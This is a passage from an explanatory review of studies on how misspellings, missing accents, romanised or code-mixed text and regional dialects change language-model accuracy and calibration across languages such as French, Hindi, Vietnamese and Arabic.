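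Even in English, these experiments also differ from most applications, where the format rule usually stays the same in the system prompt while users write in whatever tone they like. Zhan and colleagues changed the rule itself, Dong and colleagues reworded the rule and the request together, and Mason changed the system prompt but kept the user's messages the same. None of these experiments kept the format rule fixed and changed only the user's tone, as happens when one customer writes "Por favor, indíqueme" and the next writes "oye, dime".

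## Do typing errors and missing accents change the answers?

Typing errors and missing accents can both lower accuracy, but in French the effect is small. When typing errors affected one word in ten, open models lost about one to four percentage points in French, and often four to seven in Hindi or Bengali. Removing accents from the same share of French words lowered accuracy by less than one point. The models tested were all far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026.

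### What a misspelling does to the tokens

A model learns what a word means from the tokens that represent it in the training text. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the Llama 3.2 tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token but splits the typing error "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". The single token appears in many training sentences and the three-token sequence in few, so the model has had less chance to learn that the sequence also means "doctor".

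A missing accent has a similar effect. ByT5, a model that treats each byte of text as a token, uses six tokens for the French word "école" (school) and five for "ecole", because "é" takes two bytes and "e" takes one. The last four tokens are the same. A tokenizer that stores whole words might have a single token for "école" but split "ecole" into "ec" and "ole", and then the two spellings would share no tokens.

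Misspellings don't always produce more tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the Turkish word "ineğin" (the cow's) into three tokens, but the misspelling "inekin" into two. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits the correct "saatteki" (in the hour) into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but the misspelt "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are the actual parts of the word.

The familiarity of the sequence probably matters more than its length. Farsi has optional marks for short vowels, which writers normally leave out. Adding them is correct and makes the pronunciation clearer, but the models in *TokSuite* lost an average of 41% of their accuracy when the marks were added.

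### Farsi, Turkish, Italian and Chinese

*TokSuite* uses 40 easy sentence-completion questions, such as "The capital of France is". The table shows the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the study's fourteen models. A dash means the study has no such test.

| Change to the question | English | Italian | Turkish | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key pressed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
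| Other typing errors | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Typed on an English keyboard (Turkish "s" for "ş") | – | 0.18 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Wrong accent ("é" for "è") | – | 0.10 | – | – | – |

Keyboard slips did no more harm in Italian than in English, but they did more harm in Turkish and Farsi. Spelling mistakes caused more than twice as large a loss in Turkish as in Italian, a difference hidden by averaging all non-English languages together. The overall loss from noise was larger outside English (0.21 against 0.15), partly because of a 0.53 drop on a Chinese test written in Latin letters without spaces. That test measures the effect of romanisation as much as the effect of noise.

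Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the size of the model or the length of its training. For noise, their own results suggest that size and training matter a great deal. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the drop outside English was 0.26 in a model of 300 million parameters and 0.14 in one of 7 billion. They also tested publicly released models, which had far more training than the study's own:

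| Model | Noise in English | Noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Study's model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Study's model with the Qwen3 tokenizer | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.03 | 0.14 |

Noise in English hardly affected the released models, but in the other languages it still reduced their accuracy by more than a tenth. A developer who tested only typing errors in English would miss this loss.

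The TokenMonster tokenizer, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens comes entirely from English text, had the smallest average drop in accuracy across all kinds of change. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to its consistency, since it treats "hello" the same with or without a space before it. But the TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that starts with lower accuracy has less room to drop.

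### Missing accents and typing errors in French

The most detailed study of a single language is the French benchmark by Yu and colleagues. It has 4,200 triplets, each with an original question, a lightly edited version, and a more heavily edited version that keeps all the light edits. The questions come from seven tasks: rating product reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, choosing a plausible continuation, mathematics, moral judgement, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

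In each triplet, the researchers made only one kind of edit: removing accents, removing apostrophes, or adding typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. At the higher level, they changed about 10% of the words, or 5% for apostrophes because fewer words contain them. The typing errors never changed a word's first letter, altered a word shorter than four letters, or produced another common French word.

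The next table gives the six models' accuracy on the original questions and the change in percentage points at the higher level. The figures for each kind of edit are averages of the published results for the seven tasks.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accents removed | Apostrophes removed | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | −0.6 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.4% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
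| Qwen3 32B | 80.7% | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% | −0.9 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.7% | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Across the three kinds of edit combined, accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 points. After correction for the number of comparisons, the fall was statistically significant only for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

These figures probably understate the effect of never typing accents. People who write this way omit every accent, including those on words such as "où" that the benchmark left unchanged.

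More answers changed between right and wrong than the small net losses suggest. With the heavier edits, Qwen3 8B went from right to wrong on 3.4% of questions and from wrong to right on 1.6%.

### Probabilities can worsen before an answer changes

Accuracy can change only when a different option becomes the most probable. The *Brier score* also reflects smaller changes in the probabilities. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and 1 if the option is correct or 0 if it is wrong. Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

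Here is an invented question with four options, of which C is correct:

| Version | A | B | C | D | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | C, right | 0.12 |
| Light edits | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | C, right | 0.50 |
| Heavier edits | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | D, wrong | 0.62 |

The Brier score for the original is 0.10² + 0.10² + (1 − 0.70)² + 0.10² = 0.12. The light edits reduce the probability of C from 0.70 to 0.40, which raises the Brier score to 0.50. Accuracy doesn't change because C is still the most probable answer, but a small further shift in probability would change the answer.

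The French results are consistent with this. Yu and colleagues divided the questions that each model had answered correctly into four equal groups by the gap between the two most probable options. With the heavier edits, the group with the smallest gaps contained 83–94% of the answers that changed from right to wrong in five of the models, and 63% in Gemma 3 4B.

This also explains how a larger model can keep its accuracy while its probabilities get worse. The heavier edits lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 1.6 points in Qwen3 8B and 1.5 points in Qwen3 32B, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the smaller model and only 0.7 points in the larger one. For Qwen3 32B, the rise in the Brier score from 0.276 to 0.289 was statistically significant, although the fall in accuracy was not.

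A misspelt word usually still helps the model. Yu and colleagues found that deleting the altered words reduced the correct answer's lead more, on average, than misspelling them did. But on the questions that misspelling flipped from right to wrong, the two smaller Gemma models did better without the word than with its misspelling. The researchers selected those questions because the misspelt version had failed, which explains part of this result.

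### Correcting the probabilities or the spelling

A model is *well calibrated* if answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Gemma 3 27B was overconfident, with an average gap of 16 points between probability and accuracy on the original French questions. A standard correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's scores for the options by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

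probability of option y = exp(score of y / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all options

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy cannot change.

Yu and colleagues chose T for each model using 840 original questions, then applied it to edited versions of other questions. For Gemma 3 27B with the heavier edits, the gap shrank from 16.6 to 3.1 points and the Brier score improved from 0.379 to 0.323. Fitting T on edited questions would have given nearly the same value (2.37 instead of 2.38). The correction removes overconfidence that was already present on clean text, so it does not undo the damage from misspellings. It still helps developers who send low-confidence answers to a person for review, because one setting works for both clean and misspelt messages.

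Correcting the spelling recovers some of the lost accuracy. The researchers ran the questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted its first suggestion if that restored an accent or apostrophe or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. With the heavier edits, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Qwen3 8B rose from 72.2% to 73.1%, recovering about half of the drop from its original 74.0%. The corrections changed 83 of that model's answers from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong. The checker changed almost nothing on questions without added errors.

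Combining the two methods gave the best Brier score for every model at both levels of editing. For Qwen3 8B with the heavier edits, the combined score was 0.374, close to 0.370 for the original questions. The restoration results are probably somewhat optimistic because the rules for accepting a suggestion matched the kinds of error that the researchers introduced.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

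*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared languages using MULTYPO, a program that imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring one, inserts an extra letter, leaves one out, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It alters long words more often than short ones, and never changes numbers or the first letter of a word. At a rate of 10%, it makes one error for every ten words.

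At least 15 people per language judged whether the typing errors looked natural. In French, they accepted an average of 9.6 out of 15 sentences with MULTYPO's errors, compared with 6.7 when the errors ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was the only language in which MULTYPO's errors looked no more natural than errors that ignored the layout.

Realistic typing errors can reduce accuracy less than random ones. On school mathematics in four languages, with an error rate of 40%, Gemma 3 4B scored 42.7% with MULTYPO's keyboard-based errors and 26.0% with errors generated without regard to the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training data may have included realistic errors. Studies that use random errors may therefore overstate the harm to real users.

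They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and the other half were versions tuned to follow instructions.

**Tasks.** On reading comprehension, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' accuracy fell from over 50% to about 45% at an error rate of 10%. On school mathematics, where the models had to write out their steps, it fell from about 40% to 27% at a rate of 70%. Their accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at 10%. But in Yu and colleagues' French results, typing errors in 10% of words lowered scores on this last task by 8.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 6.3 points for Gemma 3 12B.

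At a rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%. Larger OLMo models also lost less, but the Qwen models did not follow this trend, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest.

Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on clean text, but they often lost at least as many points when the text contained typing errors. On mathematics, the tuned Gemma models dropped from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. More worked examples in the prompt raised the models' scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelt text.

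**Language.** The table shows the relative loss at a rate of 10%, averaged over the tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% (a gain) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
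| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models handle typing errors best in languages that have plenty of training data and use Latin letters. The results for Hindi and Bengali support this, but Qwen's scores fell more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The averages also cover different tasks for different languages. Greek's small drop may partly reflect the absence of mathematics questions, which were among the most sensitive to errors.

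Errors in the source text harmed translations from English less than translations into English. The difference was clearest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have their own scripts and relatively little training data.

### Why does a 10% error rate cost more in one study than in the other?

Typing errors alone, at a 10% rate in French, lowered scores by similar amounts in the two studies. The loss was 0.9 to 4.0 points in Yu and colleagues' study, and 1.5 points for Gemma, 1.8 for Qwen and 2.9 for OLMo in Zhao and colleagues' study. The headline results are further apart, with a loss of about five points for Qwen on reading comprehension and 0.63 to 1.79 points in the French study. The French figures include missing accents and apostrophes, which do little harm, while the Qwen figure is an average over twelve languages, including Bengali, Armenian and Tamil.

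The models differ too. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen average includes models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, whereas the smallest Qwen model in the French study has 8 billion. Zhao and colleagues' program also made more kinds of error and put them in the three worked examples before each question, while Yu and colleagues gave no examples. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the number of examples hardly changed the loss, and model size had no consistent effect among the Qwen models. Neither study measured how much the extra kinds of error contributed.

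The difference in scoring is another possible explanation. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed options, while Zhao and colleagues let the models write their answers and drew the tokens at random. With random drawing, lowering the probability of the correct option can cause more wrong answers even if that option is still the most likely. The French figures suggest that this effect is usually small. If those models had drawn their answers at random from the measured probabilities, five of the six would have lost more to the heavier edits than they did. The extra loss would have been about 0.2 points or less for four of them, but Qwen3 32B would have lost 1.5 points instead of 0.7.

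Unreadable answers may matter more, though this is conjecture. Qwen3 8B answered over 90% of the French reading questions correctly when the program compared option probabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the Qwen models averaged little more than 50% on the same test, even with clean text. Smaller models and harder languages explain some of that gap, but the limit of 100 tokens per reply may also have cut off answers that began with reasoning. If typing errors led the models to write longer replies, some of the five-point drop would reflect problems with format rather than knowledge. Zhao and colleagues do not report the number of unreadable replies, which could settle this.

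### Errors specific to one language

MULTYPO does not cover Japanese or Chinese, where people usually type the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list. This makes other errors likely, such as choosing a character with the right sound but the wrong meaning. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, average accuracy on clean prompts was 60.9%. It fell by 6.7 points with replaced characters and by 4.7 points with swapped ones, but by only 0.4 points with wrong characters that sound the same. The small loss is surprising because a same-sound error can change the written meaning. Models may have learned to handle such errors because they are common in Japanese text online, but that explanation is untested.

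In Yorùbá, a West African language, accents mark tone and distinguish words: "ọkọ" is a husband, "ọkọ̀" a vehicle and "ọkọ́" a hoe. Leaving them out can remove information the question needs, which happens less often in French. The small losses in French therefore don't show how much missing tone marks would affect answers in Yorùbá. Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025) have studied typing errors in Yorùbá questions.

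### Typing errors and the required format

Neither of the two large studies shows how typing errors affect format compliance. The French study, like *TokSuite*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, so the models wrote no answers whose format could be checked. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the models wrote their answers, but the errors were only in the questions and examples, not in the instructions.

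Real users also misspell the instructions. Someone who types "solo un JSNO con ciudad y habitnates" has misspelled both the format and a field name. A model that copies "habitnates" into its reply would produce valid JSON with the wrong key.

One hint that errors affect the form of the output comes from translation. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added errors to English instructions and found that the outputs became consistently longer. In one reply, the model offered its help and announced the translation before giving it. If longer outputs often contain such remarks, a program that expects only the translation, or only a JSON object, would reject more outputs.

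## Do script, code-mixing and dialect change the answers?

Script, code-mixing and dialect can all change the answers. Writing an Indian language in Latin letters often lowers accuracy, while adding English words to a question can raise it. Dialect makes almost no difference in northern Vietnamese, but in central Vietnamese it lowers scores on one task by up to ten percentage points. The losses are largest in small models.

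### One Hindi question in four forms

A Hindi speaker who wants to know the population of Jaipur could write:

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Native script | जयपुर की जनसंख्या कितनी है? |
| Romanised | Jaipur ki jansankhya kitni hai? |
| Code-mixed, Hindi words in native script | जयपुर की population कितनी है? |
| Code-mixed and romanised | Jaipur ki population kitni hai? |

The first two forms use the same words in different scripts. The other two replace the Hindi word for population with the English one. Researchers call both kinds of change "code-mixed", which makes their results easy to confuse.

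Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling because schools teach Hindi in its native script, Devanagari. Official systems for writing Hindi in Latin letters use marks such as "ā" and "ṭ" that few people type. Without the marks, "a" can be a short or a long vowel and "t" can be either of two consonants, so people spell by ear and shorten words as they like. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, quote a message that asks what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer spells "kya" (what) in two ways and shortens "nahin" (not) to "ni". A model's tokenizer can also split each new spelling into different tokens, as it does with typing errors.

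### Romanised messages to a health service

The message came from a WhatsApp service for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Khullar and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised (written in Latin letters).

Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or one with insufficient information. The researchers compared the labels with those of human annotators and calculated an F1 score for each label:

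F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the emergency label, precision is the share of messages labelled as emergencies that were emergencies, and recall is the share of real emergencies that the model found. *Weighted F1* averages the F1 scores of the three labels, giving more weight to common labels.

Khullar and colleagues put the average penalty for romanised messages at 8.6%, without naming the metric or saying whether they mean points or per cent. Their scores by language for two of the models suggest points of weighted F1:

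| Weighted F1 | GPT-4o, native script | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native script | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |

The average loss in this table is 8.9 points, or 11% of the native-script score, so 8.6 fits points better.

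The penalty per message is smaller, because Hindi has the smallest gap on average and makes up 40% of the romanised messages. Across all messages, GPT-4o lost 2.6 points and Qwen3-80B lost 7.7. Khullar and colleagues estimate that romanisation could cause nearly two million extra errors among the organisation's 41 million users. This estimate is very rough, because they treat the 8.6 as an error rate and apply it to the 56% of users they expect to write in Latin letters.

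People who write in Latin letters might also ask different questions, so the researchers had GPT-4o translate the same 453 English health prompts into both scripts. The romanised versions scored 5.4 points lower on average across five models. Converting the real romanised messages into native script also raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. The script itself therefore accounts for much of the gap.

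The errors were mostly on the side of caution. These are averages for four of the best models:

| Correct label and model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled correctly | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency, labelled correctly | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

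Models found emergencies almost as often in romanised messages, but they were twice as likely to treat an ordinary question as too vague. GPT-4o did this with the message about the eighth month, even though it correctly described the message as a general inquiry in its explanation. The model labelled a similar English message, "8month pregnancy tips", as a non-emergency.

Khullar and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to check whether Qwen3-32B had correctly interpreted the romanised messages it labelled wrongly, based on the reasoning it wrote before each label. It had done so in 73% of these cases in Hindi but only 19% in Kannada. Better handling of romanised vocabulary would therefore help more in Kannada than in Hindi. On the translated health prompts, romanised text still scored 3.8 points lower when the model had interpreted both versions correctly.

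The models had to return their labels as JSON. The study does not report how many replies were unreadable, so it can't show whether romanisation also affected the format.

### English text with Indian words

Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, tested text that is both romanised and code-mixed. They took 100 English items from each of seven tasks, including school mathematics, product reviews and toxic text. A language model replaced some of the words with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil words, and software converted these into Latin letters. Each item appears in four languages at three levels of mixing, for a total of 8,400 items.

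The levels are labelled 25%, 50% and 75%, but the measured share of replaced words averaged 25%, 29% and 36%, excluding names, numbers and other protected text. Many items are therefore still mostly English. In one product description at the middle level, "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot", the only Tamil word is "marrum" (and).

The table shows eight of the 19 models. The last column is the *Register Defection Rate*, the share of replies to mixed prompts that were mainly in English, averaged over the three levels.

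| Model | Accuracy in English | Lightest mixing | Heaviest mixing | Register Defection Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 35.9% |
| Sarvam 30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 56.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 48.6% | 47.9% | 99.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 38.6% | 36.4% | 32.9% | 16.5% |
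| Mistral 3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 33.8% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.5 points lower with the heaviest mixing than in English, but 5.3 points of that drop had already appeared at the lightest level. Most other models show the same pattern, which doesn't support Das and colleagues' description of a severe decline as mixing increases. A few foreign words seem to cause most of the drop, unless the mixed items are also harder for some other reason.

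One such reason could be unnatural romanisation. A printed Tamil example spells the word for "question" as "ghelvi", which Tamil speakers usually write as "kelvi", and includes longer strings that are hardly recognisable. The results also list identical figures in every column for Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, apparently because of a copying error.

### Replies that revert to English

Every prompt included an instruction to reply in the same language and script as the input. In pilot tests without that instruction, all the models defaulted to English. A reply counts as a defection if more than 70% of its words are English.

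That threshold is a problem when the prompt is mostly English. At the lightest level, about 75% of the words are English, so a reply with the same mixture would count as a defection. In the mathematics problems, such a reply would count as one even at the heaviest level. Das and colleagues also report a defection rate of 99.9% for models they had trained on mixed text, which they attribute to the Latin script of the replies. Rates near 100% are therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the instruction.

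The change between mixing levels is more informative. A faithful reply should contain less English as mixing gets heavier, but Claude Opus 4.6's defection rate rose from 31.4% at the lightest level to 40.6% at the heaviest.

Replying in the wrong language and giving a wrong answer are largely separate failures. Given code-mixed prompts, Llama 3.1 8B replied in English almost every time but lost only about 2 points of accuracy. Airavata 7B, a model built for Hindi, usually replied in the mixed language but lost almost 6 points.

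Das and colleagues also put three worked examples in the prompt. They conclude that the examples steadied the format of the replies more than the reasoning, because fewer replies reverted to English and mathematics scores hardly improved. However, they don't report how often replies reverted to English when the prompt included examples. Overall accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on mixed items and by about as much on English items, so the gap between them barely moved (for Claude Opus 4.6, from 7.5 to 7.0 points). Since the models had no mixed language to keep to on the English items, the examples probably helped in some more general way, such as by showing what kind of answer each task required.

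### Questions that gain from English words

Code-mixing looks much better in a study that starts from Indian languages. *IndicKLAR* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 2,619 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. The questions were in English and 18 Indian languages, and 11 of the Indian languages also had a code-mixed version, with the English words in Latin letters and the rest in native script.

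Accuracy was 10–20% higher with code-mixed questions than with native script, which probably means percentage points. For Sarvam-1, an Indian model tested separately, the gains ranged from 9 to 29 points:

| Sarvam-1 | Native script | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| Gujarati | 61.2% | 73.8% |
| Odia | 45.0% | 73.6% |
| Hindi | 43.9% | 72.9% |

The model scored 73.7% in English. Its scores on code-mixed prompts were almost the same across languages, although its native-script scores differed by up to 20 points. It may be relying mostly on the English words in the code-mixed prompts.

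Names seem especially important. Mazumder and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with only the name in English and the rest in an Indian language, and questions with only the name in the Indian language and the rest in English. Accuracy was higher with the English name in all five languages tested. In Telugu, it was 63.5% with only the name in English and 50.8% with everything except the name in English.

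The language of the answer could explain part of the gain from mixing. One example question in Hindi, about a footballer's citizenship, requires the answer "ब्राज़िल" (Brazil) in native script. The code-mixed questions derive from the English ones, and if "Brazil" also counts as correct for them, the model can produce an easier word. The native-script score would then partly measure how well the model writes names in Hindi.

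The researchers also tested questions that were romanised but contained no English words, to find out whether the Latin alphabet alone helps. Results were much worse than for the code-mixed questions and little better than for native script. For example, when asked for the official language of the Kingdom of Sicily, the model failed in native script and with the romanised "sīsīlī ka sāmrājya", but succeeded with "Sicily ka samrajya ki official language kya hai?".

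That comparison may make romanisation look worse than it is, because a model did the romanising in the printed examples. It turned the Assamese for "Soviet" into "Choviyee Soobheet", which is much harder to recognise than what a person would have written.

### Does code-mixing help or harm?

It depends on what the user would have written instead:

| Study | Original form | Changed form | Effect |
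|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Native script | Romanised | −8.6, probably points of F1 |
| Das and colleagues | English | Romanised and code-mixed | −7.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Mazumder and colleagues | English | Code-mixed, native script kept | Average within about 5 points of English |
| Mazumder and colleagues | Native script | Code-mixed, native script kept | +10 to 20 points |

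Both studies of code-mixing found that models do somewhat worse on mixed questions than on English ones. Das and colleagues did not test a native-script version, so their results don't show whether mixing leads to worse answers for someone who would otherwise write pure Hindi. Mazumder and colleagues compared mixed questions with native-script ones and found that models did better on the mixed ones.

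Romanisation alone lowered scores on the health messages but slightly raised them on the factual questions. One likely reason is that the models in the factual-question study were small and had more trouble with native script. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 59% of the Hindi questions correctly but 84% of the English ones. The larger models in the health study did about as well in native script as in English, so romanisation could only lower their scores. The spelling in real messages is also less regular.

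For the question about Jaipur, these results suggest that "population" is at least as safe as "jansankhya", and that native script is safer than Latin letters if the model is good at Hindi. No study has tested this directly by putting the same human-written questions into all four forms.

### Six dialects of Vietnamese

Dialects can differ in vocabulary as well as spelling. In central Vietnam, "where" is often "mô" instead of the standard "đâu", and "why" is "răng", which means "tooth" in standard Vietnamese. A model trained only on standard Vietnamese could misread these question words.

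For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), people from six regions rewrote 400 items in their own dialects. The items cover four tasks: recognising emotions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and multiple-choice reading. Ten models, nine of them open with up to 9 billion parameters, scored an average of 2.8 points lower on the dialect versions.

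The table also gives each dialect's *perplexity* for a small model, relative to standard Vietnamese. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. A ratio of 2 means that the model assigned each token about half as much probability, on average.

| Dialect | Relative perplexity | Loss, all tasks | Loss, questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 (a gain) | 0.2 |
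| Southern | 1.49 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | 6.2 | 9.8 |

Standard written Vietnamese is close to the northern variety, which explains the first row. The losses grow almost exactly in line with perplexity, so unfamiliar text is a plausible cause. Losses were largest on questions about a passage, perhaps because the passage stayed in standard Vietnamese and the model had to match dialect words in the question to standard words in the passage.

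Some rewrites may have changed the meaning. Reviewers judged that 72.1% fully preserved it, 21.4% partly and 6.5% not at all. But GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points in the dialect spoken from Quang Binh to Hue, while Qwen2.5 3B lost 10.4. If the rewrites had made many items unanswerable, GPT-4o would have lost more too.

A model can also seem robust because it is poor at a task. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored exactly 33% in standard Vietnamese and all six dialects when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The task has three possible labels, so a model that always chose the same one would get that score.

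In tests by Tran and colleagues, Mistral 7B's score on questions about a passage fell from 54.3 to 30.5 in the dialect of Nghe An and Ha Tinh. They required replies in JSON but don't report how many couldn't be parsed, so the drop could include parse failures as well as misunderstandings.

### Changing one feature of Egyptian Arabic

Rewriting a whole sentence doesn't show how much each feature of a dialect matters, so in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) changed grammatical features one at a time. They compared Cairene Arabic, the prestigious dialect of Cairo, with Sa'idi Arabic, which many people in southern Egypt speak. As a control, they also replaced each feature with a nonsense form. For example, they replaced the Cairene future prefix "h-" with "d-", which does not mark the future in any Arabic dialect.

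The first test measured which version of a sentence five models ranked as most probable. Four models ranked the Cairene version first about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about half the time. When the Cairene version came first, the Sa'idi one usually came second, ahead of the nonsense, so the models had evidently learned something about Sa'idi even though it is rare in written text.

The researchers then made the same kinds of change to three sets of multiple-choice exam questions and tested three models on them. One set was already in Egyptian Arabic, and the table shows how accuracy on that set changed relative to the Cairene version, in percentage points.

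| Model | One Sa'idi feature | One nonsense form | Two or more Sa'idi features | Two or more nonsense forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | −1.4 | −4.1 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| NileChat 4B | −0.5 | −2.3 | −3.6 | −5.6 |

Jais and NileChat, which are built for Arabic, coped better with real Sa'idi features than with nonsense. Llama lost about the same with either.

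Eida and colleagues also report much larger losses of up to 36% for NileChat, but these include only questions that the model had answered correctly in Cairene. They therefore leave out every question that it got wrong in Cairene but right in Sa'idi. On questions originally written in Standard Arabic, when the two versions differed in a single dialect feature, NileChat got wrong in Sa'idi 30% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene, but it also got wrong in Cairene 28% of those it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. These changes mostly cancel out, so they show that the model is unstable, but not that it is much worse at Sa'idi.

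The exam questions did not include Sa'idi vocabulary or spelling, so a question written fully in Sa'idi would probably lower accuracy more than these few grammar changes did.

### When is a dialect more than a minor variation?

The differences are much greater between some other Arabic dialects and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of writing and news. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, had translators put 3,135 English exam questions into Standard Arabic and five dialects, then tested 19 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Accuracy was lower in the dialects than in Standard Arabic or English. The models chose between fixed options by probability, so unreadable replies did not contribute to the lower accuracy.

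One question is whether people's traits change with age, and one of its options is "only for women". The last column shows word overlap with Standard Arabic across all questions and options.

| Variety | "Only for women" | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | faqat lada an-nisa | – |
| Saudi | bas ind al-harim | 0.70 |
| Emirati | faqat ind an-nisa | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | bass and is-sittat | 0.59 |
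| Syrian | bass and in-niswan | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | ghir and l-ayalat | 0.41 |

The overlap is the number of distinct words found in both versions divided by the number found in either. For this phrase alone, Emirati and Standard Arabic share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5, while Moroccan and Standard Arabic share none. Moroccan "ghir" (only) is spelled like the standard word for "other than", so a model could interpret the option as nearly the opposite of what it means.

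An overlap of 0.41 is close to that between formal and casual Javanese in *LoraxBench*, where all the models did worse with the formal version. Such differences still count as surface variation, but for a model they are closer to a change of language than to a careless misspelling.

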